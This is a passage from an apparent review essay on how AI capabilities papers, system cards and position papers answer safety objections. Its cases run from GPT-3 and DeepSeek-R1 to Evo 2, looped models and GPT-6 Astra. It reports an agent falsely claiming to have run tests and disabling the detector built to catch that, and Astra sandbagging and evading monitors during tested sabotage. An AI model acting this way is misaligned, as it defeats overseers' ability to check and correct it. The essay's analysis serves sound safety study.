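Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. This partly supports the claim in capabilities papers that capability brings safety, since more capable models did repeat fewer misconceptions. But Ren and colleagues argue that if developers can raise a score just by training a larger model, the rise is not evidence of safety work beyond ordinary development. A test like TruthfulQA may also mostly measure general knowledge, and a correlation can't settle which explanation is right.

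The negative figures are a bigger problem for the general claim that capability brings safety. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that overall risk need not fall as capability rises, even if truthfulness improves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which evaluators might judge worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design weapons. However, the weapons benchmark tests a model's knowledge, so a model that reliably refuses to share dangerous knowledge may be safer than its score suggests.

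Ren and colleagues compared different models rather than one model before and after a change, so their results don't show how any particular paper's method would affect safety. Developers may do more safety training on their most capable models, which would make capability look more protective than it is. The study counted benchmarks, so it doesn't show that half of all safety claims in papers are wrong. The researchers suggest that people safetywash for public relations or to win grants, but they did not measure how often this happens.

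### Later evidence

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended this work to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they later set aside eight of the benchmarks as unreliable or too easy. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks for the same property. Format also mattered, as benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another whatever they were supposed to measure.

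Better reasoning alone can make a model look less biased on BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly. In recent commercial releases, developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias.

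Capability seems to be a poor guide to how AI agents behave. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks across 20 models, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, so more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers expanded the second group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. Their training may explain this, although the study could not establish the cause.

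Other reviews of research on agents are consistent with this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than greater capability alone would predict. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), researchers have repeatedly seen agents recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. A high score on a test of ethical knowledge is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do.

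### When capability does reduce harm

These results are consistent with the narrower claim that some capabilities reduce some harms. Ren and colleagues themselves accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. If a model misreads X-rays, for example, researchers who make it more accurate make patients safer.

A more capable model can reduce harm even when the number of AI errors rises. Suppose a model misses a disease in 2% of 1,000 patients, or 20 people, while doctors working alone miss it in 3% of another 2,000, or 60 people. Hospitals then use a better version for all 3,000 patients, and it misses 1%, or 30 people. The model's errors have risen from 20 to 30, but the total number of missed cases has fallen from 80 to 30. An objector who counted only the model's errors would wrongly conclude that the improvement had done harm.

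The defence is strongest when harm comes from the system failing and nobody gains much by misusing a system that works, as with an X-ray reader. It is weaker for a voice generator, because the realism that improves a dubbed film also makes a fraudulent call more convincing. General-purpose capabilities fall in between. A more reliable AI agent is less likely to delete the wrong files by accident, but it is also more useful to someone attacking a computer network.

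Such a paper can still make a good case if it names the failure its method reduces and compares the same model with and without the method. If a method halves the number of files an agent deletes by mistake, that is solid evidence for a narrow claim about safety. A separate test would be needed to show whether the agent has also become better at breaking into computers.

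## How individual capabilities papers answer specific safety objections

Counts of impact statements show how often authors use an argument, but not how well it fits the work they use it to defend. Judging the fit requires reading individual papers and asking the same questions about each: which safety objection the authors raise, where and at what length, how they reply, whether they carried out any mitigation, and what they leave out.

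Six papers and one product release illustrate the range of replies to safety objections. Four of the papers introduced the language model GPT-3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a self-modifying coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the genome model Evo 2. The other two are about language models that can reason without writing their reasoning down. The release is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. These works are prominent or raise unusual objections, and most discuss harm more than an ordinary paper does, so they can't show how common any kind of reply is.

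### GPT-3 and the threat that was "not immediate"

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) raises the objection that a model that writes convincingly will help people deceive others. Its impact statement mostly covers deliberate misuse and bias, with a short discussion of energy use. For misuse, the paper uses a method from computer security, in which analysts identify threats and then judge how likely and how damaging each one is.

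"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, begins its discussion of misuse with activities that depend on text, such as phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. Many of these require people who can write well, and a good text generator would remove that requirement. The paper reports that people found it difficult to tell several paragraphs of GPT-3's output from human writing, and calls this "a concerning milestone".

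They then asked who might use such a model. To learn about groups with low or moderate skill, they monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They found plenty of discussion of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since then. They also consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed and other well-resourced groups, because those groups don't plan in public. The analysts had noticed no change in the groups' operations.

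Finally, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" considers incentives. Attackers prefer methods that are cheap and dependable, and GPT-3 was not dependable. Suppose a disinformation bot writes coherently 99% of the time and produces 10,000 posts. About 100 will be nonsense, and a person has to look through all 10,000 to find them. The paper concludes that the threat from less skilled groups was "not immediate", but that much better reliability could change this. It predicts that researchers will eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more.

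Readers could check this reply against later events, which is rare in an impact statement. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its models. The paper's forecast was right about the direction, and the paper had stated the condition under which its reassurance would no longer hold.

The evidence was less solid than the method, because nearly all of it concerned how people had used GPT-2, a weaker model than GPT-3. OpenAI's earlier report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), was more cautious about similar monitoring and warned that an absence of visible misuse did not rule it out in future. It also mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, left that out of its discussion of misuse, although governments are among the groups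 that analysts find hardest to observe.

A second weakness involves the limitations section just before the statement, which recommends research on learning goals from people, on reinforcement learning, and on distillation, which compresses a large model into a cheaper one. These are promising ways to make a model easier to steer and less expensive to run. Yet the misuse discussion gives unreliability and poor control as the main reasons for not worrying yet, and the paper never mentions that the research it recommends would remove them.

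The GPT-3 paper expresses hope of working on mitigation through research, prototypes and coordination with other developers. Its misuse discussion doesn't mention that OpenAI at first restricted access to GPT-3 through an online service with a waiting list. The issues it covers do not include loss of control over AI systems.

### DeepSeek-R1 before and after journal review

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download, along with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. The researchers showed that a language model could learn to work through difficult mathematics and programming problems largely from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They raised no safety objection to this and listed only technical limitations, such as mixing languages and sensitivity to prompt wording.

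The preprint nonetheless describes some safety work. A late stage of training rewarded the model for harmlessness in its reasoning as well as its final answer. The preprint also cites this stage to explain a disappointing score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. The model refused some questions after the safety training, and the preprint gives an estimate that it would otherwise have scored above 70%.

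Nature published a revised version in September 2025, after eight reviewers had examined the paper, and released their reports with the authors' responses. The reviewers had asked for more information about safety, among many other things. The authors added an ethics and safety statement to the article and a long safety evaluation to its supplement.

In the new statement, they acknowledged that people could use jailbreaks to obtain dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning could make such plans more workable. The second point ties the danger to the paper's own contribution, which is rare. They also accepted that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

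The supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper compares R1 with other models on safety benchmarks, in many languages and under jailbreak attacks. It rates R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer when combined with DeepSeek's risk-control system, which flags suspicious conversations and has another model review them.

DeepSeek can run the filter on its own service, but anyone who downloads R1 can leave it out, so the R1 paper can only advise other developers to add something similar. The paper names retraining as a danger but offers no remedy, and it doesn't explain why the benefits of an open release justify the risk.

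Before journal review, the paper didn't discuss misuse. Review clearly improved it by adding specific admissions backed by tests. The reviewers influenced what readers knew about the risk, but the model had already been public for about eight months, so they couldn't affect the release that created it.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Loss of control rarely appears in the impact statements that researchers have analysed, but it is the main objection that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one to propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Successful changes accumulate over many rounds. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Only the code around the underlying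 language model changed.

A separate safety section in the main text describes what could go wrong. The agent keeps changes that raise its benchmark score, so it may also acquire flaws that the benchmark doesn't detect, and later versions may amplify them. After many rounds, its code could become too complicated for people to understand or oversee.

"Darwin Gödel Machine" answers safety objections mostly by describing precautions taken in its experiments. The agent ran under time limits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Self-modification was confined to the agent's own Python code and to coding benchmarks. An archive recorded every change, so a person could trace where a behaviour came from. The paper also suggests that developers could direct self-improvement at safety itself, for example by rewarding an agent for becoming more transparent.

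The paper reports a test of a version of this idea. The agent sometimes claimed to have run software tests that it had never run, so the researchers built a detector for these false claims and asked the agent to fix the problem. One version of the agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, although it had been told to leave them alone. The researchers found this by reading the code.

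An agent rewarded for looking honest learned to disable the check. This result is better evidence about the objection than any general discussion, and it counts partly against the paper's proposal. It also supports the paper's case for keeping a record of changes, because the researchers used that record to catch the behavior.

The precautions were proportionate to a small experiment with a fixed language model. The paper says less about what should happen as the method improves, and it names no level of performance or kind of misbehaviour at which the researchers would stop. A person can read the changes in a few dozen versions of an agent, but perhaps not in thousands. The code is also public, and someone who runs it outside the sandbox loses most of the protection.

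### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome Modeling and Design across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, faced the objection that their model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Evo 2 learns from DNA roughly as a language model learns from text. Trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, it can predict whether a mutation is harmful and generate new sequences.

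The Evo 2 paper answers the safety objection by describing a change to the training data. The data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. In tests of whether the exclusion had worked, Evo 2 was much worse at predicting the excluded viral sequences than other DNA, and it was of little use for predicting how mutations affect proteins from human viruses.

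The exclusion is a rare example of researchers giving up part of a capability because of a safety objection. It also gives up knowledge that could help scientists develop vaccines or track an epidemic. It addresses a specific danger before the model existed, when the researchers had the most control.

They then released the trained model, the code and the dataset. Anyone with suitable equipment can therefore continue the training with the missing viruses, whose genomes are in public databases. In *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better at predicting viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

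Predicting mutations is a modest ability, and a long way from building a virus. But it shows that the exclusion makes misuse harder without preventing it. The Evo 2 paper reports tests of the model as released. Because anyone can modify the model, a fuller test would have included what a determined user could turn it into.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps, or have another model read them, to look for signs of deception or sabotage. A looped model can do more of this work without writing it out, because it passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing each word. The safety objection is that it is harder for people to oversee reasoning they cannot read.

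In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) study how such models behave internally and offer guidance for designing better ones. In a 107-word appendix, they call the potential harm of their own work minor because they introduce "no new models or techniques". But they warn that, for the field as a whole, moving computation out of the chain of thought means losing both control over models' "thoughts" and the ability to interpret them, which they call a "clear negative outcome that must be avoided". They ask for more research on keeping that control before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

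This is an unusually frank criticism of a subfield by people who work in it. They also treat the danger as an inherited risk. In their NeurIPS checklist, they again separate the field's effects from the effects of their own work, which they call negligible. The main text doesn't raise the objection.

The paper's contribution may be small, but the reason it gives for this is incomplete. It presents its results as practical guidance for designing looped models and says they should help researchers transfer improvements from ordinary models. Someone who wanted to build a more capable looped model could use that guidance.

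More surprisingly, the paper does not connect the objection to its own findings, some of which bear on it directly. Of the four looped models it examines, three settled quickly into a stable cycle, in which each layer did nearly the same thing on every pass. The paper also decodes the models' internal states partway through the computation to find each model's leading answer at that point. Regular behaviour and readable intermediate answers might make silent reasoning easier to monitor. The fourth model, Ouro, never settled, and its internal pattern drifted when it ran for more loops than in training, which might make monitoring harder. A paragraph on either point would have given readers new information about the danger described in the appendix.

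Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that looping can make a model's reasoning more faithful to its answers. A written chain of thought may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. When they read off a provisional answer after each loop of their model, Ouro, they found that these answers changed as the computation went on, which suggests that the loops helped determine the final answer. They also report that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses when it used more loops.

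These experiments answer part of the objection. A written explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning is a poor basis for oversight, and Zhu and colleagues are right to compare looping with the chains of thought that models really produce. But a provisional answer to a yes-or-no question is much less informative than a written plan. A monitor looking for sabotage needs to know why a model is editing a file, and a series of provisional answers would not reveal that. The last result does little to settle the objection, because harmful replies to users are a different problem from hidden reasoning.

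### GPT-6 Astra and the separate system card

The objection became practical when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve OpenAI's forthcoming model would also make less of its thinking visible. Journalists identified the technique as recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that some experts saw a dangerous step towards opaque reasoning, and that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the model's chain of thought interpretable.

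OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, with a system card and a summary of the card in about 800 words, *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The company described safeguards it had already put in place, including stronger protection against jailbreaks, stricter isolation of the model inside the company, and monitoring of every external use in which the model operates tools.

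About 240 words of the summary concern oversight. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

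OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the model anyway. Most of the evasion occurred only when testers asked for it. The company had seen no sign that the model hid messages in innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. A model may receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because its monitors detect less, and OpenAI had just reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitors. OpenAI's evidence that Astra rarely does so without instructions helps, but that evidence also depends on the ability to detect evasion. OpenAI added the right qualification only on September 9, six days after the release, when it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System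 Card* (2026) and expanded the limitations. The revised section cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of monitoring.

According to Gizmodo, the company also wrote in the card that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", without saying how it would define the limit. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than architectural changes. If he is right, looping is less to blame than critics feared, but the objection becomes broader because any more capable model would tend to be harder to oversee, whatever its design. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, left open whether looping hides a model's reasoning.

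### Whether system cards have replaced the discussion in papers

In 2020, OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 and what its researchers feared about it in the same document. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety, and attached a long system card. The public learned about Astra's architecture from the press, and six days after the release Raschka still called the reports rumours.

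OpenAI has moved the safety discussion for its main models into system cards, but the larger change is that it has largely stopped publishing detailed research papers about them. DeepSeek, by contrast, added a safety evaluation to the R1 paper as a result of journal review. Two companies are too few to establish an industry trend.

A card has some advantages over an impact statement. It covers a finished product, so the company can test that product and describe safeguards in operation. The company can also correct the text quickly, as OpenAI did. But no conference or journal reviews a card, and nobody outside the company can insist on an answer as Nature's reviewers could. The format also suits questions about a product better than questions about a method. OpenAI's summary explains how the company monitors Astra but doesn't mention the architecture, so it doesn't answer Blayney and colleagues'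 question of whether developers should deploy looped models at scale before they know how to oversee them.

OpenAI has also published some of its replies elsewhere. Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called in *An Alien Mind* (2026) for stronger safeguards and international coordination. His essay includes a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better ones. OpenAI's full reply to the objections is spread across the summary, the card, the essay and remarks to journalists.

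### "Perplexity and Intelligence" and the objection to speed

Another objection is that even if each model is acceptable by itself, a laboratory's overall progress may be too fast for safety research, regulators and the public to keep up. Pachocki (2026) took up this subject in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 and published data on how quickly OpenAI's models were improving.

The data concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success by log-perplexity, the average surprise of the model at each token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen:

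log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ given the earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measured 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement.

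Pachocki acknowledged the concern about speed. He expected further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, and wrote that he didn't know what they would be or whether OpenAI was testing for them. He also expected current methods of auditing models to become less effective, and models to become more aware of being tested. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

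He replied by proposing "common limits". Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level, measured by perplexity and other indicators, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. He admitted that publishing the data would help competitors, but considered this "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry".

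The proposal has technical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,000. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,600, their log-perplexities per token are 0.80 and about 0.63, so a common limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Several OpenAI researchers replied that this was easy to correct and that they were not yet making a specific proposal. Dividing total surprise by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the discrepancy.

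A limit on pretraining would also leave out everything developers do afterwards. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including the methods that produced reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have covered that progress. Mowshowitz still welcomed perplexity as one of several measures and urged other laboratories to publish their own figures.

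Zach Stein-Perlman raised a more basic objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He argued that even if every company stopped at the limit, researchers would keep discovering better methods, and progress could resume abruptly when the limit ended. He also doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He preferred limits on computing power or delays before deployment.

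draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with better perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. The post presents this as a reason to worry about trying to improve the score. It is also an argument for Pachocki's choice of measure. If lower perplexity reliably makes oversight harder, then a limit on perplexity would restrict the quantity that matters, at least until developers changed the relationship with a new architecture.

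Pachocki's post answers the objection only in part. He accepted the strongest version of it and gave outsiders data to check it, though doing so was somewhat against his company's interests. But his proposal sets no figure for the limit and no date for agreeing on one, and it depends on competitors joining. He does not say what OpenAI would do if they refused. Readers who believe progress is already too fast will find that he confirms their concern and plans for a later agreement about slowing down.

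### Replies that engage and replies that mention

The table compares the cases. The length and position of a reply turn out to be poor guides to what the authors did.

| Work | Main objection | Where authors discuss it | Reply | Mitigation carried out | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Fluent text helps people deceive others | Main text; impact statement of 4,337 words | The threat is not immediate but will grow | Monitoring of forums; no safeguard described in the misuse discussion | That the authors' research agenda would remove the barriers to misuse |
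| DeepSeek-R1, preprint | None stated | Nowhere | None | Safety training | Misuse of better reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1, Nature | Jailbreaks, more workable dangerous plans, retraining | Statement in the article; long supplement | Moderately safe alone, safer with a filter | Safety tests and a filter | A remedy for retraining |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-modification may escape oversight | Section in the main text; experiment in an appendix | Precautions suit the present system | Sandbox, time limits, record of changes | When the authors would stop |
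| Evo 2 | Design of dangerous viruses | Main text and methods | The model never saw the relevant genomes | Exclusion of data, with tests | What users could restore by retraining |
| Ouro | Silent reasoning may be hard to trust | Section in the main text | Looping makes reasoning more faithful | Tests, but no new safeguard | Whether a monitor could detect a harmful plan |
| Blayney and colleagues | Silent reasoning is hard to oversee | Appendix of 107 words | The paper's own effect is minor; the field needs more research | None | What the paper's findings mean for oversight |
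| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks; weaker monitoring | Separate summary of about 800 words; system card | Better behaviour and added safeguards | Jailbreak protection, isolation, monitoring | The limit on further loss of monitoring |

One way to tell whether authors engaged with an objection is to ask whether their research would have been different if they hadn't discussed it. Without the objection about viruses, Evo 2 would have had different training data and abilities. Blayney and colleagues would have run the same experiments and published the same results without their appendix. The appendix told readers something true and important, but the objection it discussed did not affect the research.

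Taking precautions can matter more than discussing risks. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1 to avoid harmful responses before they wrote anything about misuse, and accepted a lower score on one benchmark as a result. But the preprint reported no tests of that training against an attacker, so readers could not judge whether it was adequate. The later version included such tests, which allowed readers to criticize the safeguard.

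Papers can also answer safety objections with evidence, if the researchers look for results that might reflect badly on their work. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives an example of its agent cheating, and OpenAI reported that Astra could evade its monitors. Both disclosures made the accompanying reassurances easier to doubt and more informative. A reply is also more useful when it states what would change the researchers' minds. The GPT-3 paper gives one such condition, better reliability, but doesn't say how it would be measured. OpenAI's limit on the loss of monitoring resembles such a condition, but it is undefined, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

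The strongest possible reply to a safety objection is to leave a dangerous result unpublished or to drop a risky experiment. Unpublished results cannot appear in a set of published papers, and papers rarely mention dropped experiments. Evo 2 comes closest in this set, because it withholds an ability and publishes the rest.

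## Alternative-views sections in position papers

Researchers choose which safety objections to raise in an ordinary research paper, and conference rules do not require them to present the case against doing the work at all. ICML comes closer to requiring this in position papers, which are written to defend a view, because they must include a section that answers opponents. If the view is that something risky should be built, the argument against building it naturally belongs in that section.

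### What the conferences require

ICML introduced its position-paper track in 2024. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, the track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), invited papers on many subjects, including the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community". In January 2024 Wagstaff added six criteria for reviewers, none of which concerned opposing views.

For 2025, ICML made an "Alternative Views" section compulsory and told reviewers to assess it. Authors had to address at least one opposing position that was "viable (not strawmen)". Two days before the deadline, the organisers clarified that the section had to be in the paper's main body. Reviewers were therefore likely to read it, but, unlike an impact statement, it took space from the paper's own argument. For 2026, ICML changed "viable" to "credible" and added that a position must be falsifiable, meaning that some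 possible evidence would count against it.

NeurIPS started its own position paper track in 2025 and let authors include an alternative-views section "if appropriate". For 2026, it encouraged authors to consider how people who disagree might respond, but still did not require it. NeurIPS also exempts position papers from its checklist, so an author can argue for a new capability without answering the checklist's questions about harm.

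| Track | Alternative-views section | What the call tells reviewers or authors about opposing views | Impact statement or checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Not mentioned in Wagstaff's announcement | Nothing | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| ICML 2025 | Required | Answer a "viable" opposing position | Impact statement optional |
| ICML 2026 | Required | Answer a "credible" opposing position | Impact statement not required |
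| NeurIPS 2025 | Optional | Answer opposing positions "if relevant" | No checklist |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged | Invite "discussion and refutation" | No checklist |

Even ICML's rule has a large gap, because authors choose which opposing views to address. One is enough, and it need not concern safety. Someone who wants to build a more autonomous AI agent can satisfy the rule by responding to the objection that the agent won't work.

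Reviewers can object when a position paper responds to a weak opposing view, but they need the time and the opportunity. NeurIPS reported in *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* that it considered 496 papers in 2025 and accepted 40. It replaced the usual exchange between authors and reviewers with a survey of authors. When NeurIPS later announced that authors and reviewers would be able to discuss papers in 2026, it disclosed that about 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive.

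### Stating an opponent's case

Suppose an author proposes that developers let AI agents train their own successors. If she took up the safety objection in an alternative-views section, she would have to describe someone who thinks developers should not do this, give that person's reasons, and explain why the reasons fail or how far they hold. In an impact statement, she could list possible effects without presenting an opposing view, writing only that the proposal carries risks and that people should be careful. She writes both sides of an alternative-views section and has the last word, so the section's usefulness depends largely on how fairly she describes the opponent.

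To check for a strawman, a reader can ask whether anyone holds the view, whether those people would accept the description of their main reason, and whether the reply addresses that reason. In this example, a strawman opponent would think all automation of research is dangerous, and the author could reply that automation has helped many sciences. That reply would not address a credible opponent's argument that people can check only a little of what the agents do, so a flaw could pass through several generations before anyone noticed.

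Citations help with this test but do not settle it, because an author can cite a critic and misdescribe her, or cite nobody and construct a better objection than any critic has published. A concession is also useful evidence if the author gives up part of her position, for example by agreeing not to build a system until someone can monitor it, rather than just agreeing that safety matters.

### What researchers have counted

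Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of alternative-views sections, so the examples below show what authors do but not how often. The nearest study, *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026), used a language model to classify 191 papers from the two tracks. The set excludes papers withdrawn after rejection or rejected without review. The study classified 143 papers (75%) as proposals to improve an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark, and 33 (17%) as arguments for a new direction. Many position papers therefore have no new capability to defend.

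The study checked whether authors stated what evidence would refute their position, but it recorded nothing about alternative views. One paper in 191 stated such evidence, although the language model could suggest some for every paper. Authors who never say what would count against their position can more easily answer an objection without reconsidering that position. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring a sentence about such evidence at the end of the introduction, though their own introduction lacks one.

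The paper's alternative-views section is nonetheless a good example of the form. The paper argues that the tracks should solicit more papers that open new directions. It considers the objection that criticism has to come first, and acknowledges that its own historical examples support this, since researchers had to see the faults of earlier networks before the transformer could replace them. It accepts the objection in part and narrows its claim to say that criticism may be necessary but may not automatically lead to new directions. The section's main weakness is that it doesn't name anyone who holds the three views it answers.

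### The case for open-ended AI

Authors who favour a powerful capability have a harder task. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) appeared in ICML's first position track, before an alternative-views section was compulsory, and its main text does not have one. The paper, from Google DeepMind, argues that any artificial superhuman intelligence, a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. Roughly, it must keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from.

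They define this mathematically. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E means the expected value. An observer who stops learning at time t will always face something harder to predict later. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

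E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the earlier products makes a later one easier to predict.

The novelty condition is close to a mathematical statement of a safety objection. Safety testers who examine a system only once are like the observer who stops learning at time t, and the system's behavior will eventually become harder for them to predict. Surprising behavior is not necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Hughes and colleagues use as an example, surprised experts without hurting anyone. But if a general system acts in the world, its developers cannot rely on a single round of tests before release.

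Hughes and colleagues write in a section on safety that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and that nobody has solved the problem of directing them while keeping them open-ended. They discuss misuse, agents that pursue the wrong goal, people's inability to understand what a system produces, and societies that adapt too slowly. They cite other work on these dangers, including that of Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman on the tension between control and creativity. They concede that a system with these problems is not one "we should be striving to build".

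They don't describe an opponent who rejects the project. Such an opponent could argue that researchers should not work towards a general open-ended system until they know how to control it, because nobody knows how yet and some failures would be irreversible. Hughes and colleagues offer three arguments that bear on this objection, but they don't apply them to the objection in full.

The paper argues that safety and open-endedness should advance together because the right safety methods may depend on how the system is designed. This is a good reason to experiment with limited systems, such as the paper's example of AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world and produced less and less that was new after about a month of training. The argument does not show that anyone should build a general system before the safety methods work.

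They also suggest that if some failures are unavoidable, people and AI systems should adapt to each failure together and become safer as a result. This assumes that people will remain able to adapt, which is the main point in dispute, because those who fear a permanent loss of control doubt it.

Their remaining argument resembles the claim that capability brings safety. They argue that a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from its products, so keeping it understandable is part of making it useful. However, the definition of open-endedness requires only that an observer's error keeps falling, not that it becomes small. An overseer whose expected error falls from 0.90 to 0.89 after studying a thousand more products meets this condition but understands almost nothing. Understanding also doesn't prevent misuse, since a person who understands a new poison can still use it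 to harm others.

The paper responds much better to a competing technical view. Some researchers expect that training on ever larger fixed datasets will be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. Hughes and colleagues present the best argument for this view, which is that any such system, if built, will have learned from some total body of data, so a sufficient dataset must be possible. They accept this but reply that probably nobody can collect the data efficiently in advance, because the system has to choose its next experiences based on what it has already found. They could have treated the argument against building superhuman AI the same way, by conceding what is right in it and answering the rest.

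The paper's conclusion could even help someone who wants to prevent superhuman intelligence, because if open-endedness is essential for it, they have a reason to restrict open-ended systems. The paper establishes at most what a superhuman system would need, so readers still need a separate argument for building one.

### Newer papers in favour of a capability

An author looking for credible safety opponents can find them at the same conference. According to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025*, the 2025 position paper track accepted both *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, by Seungwook Han and colleagues, and *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

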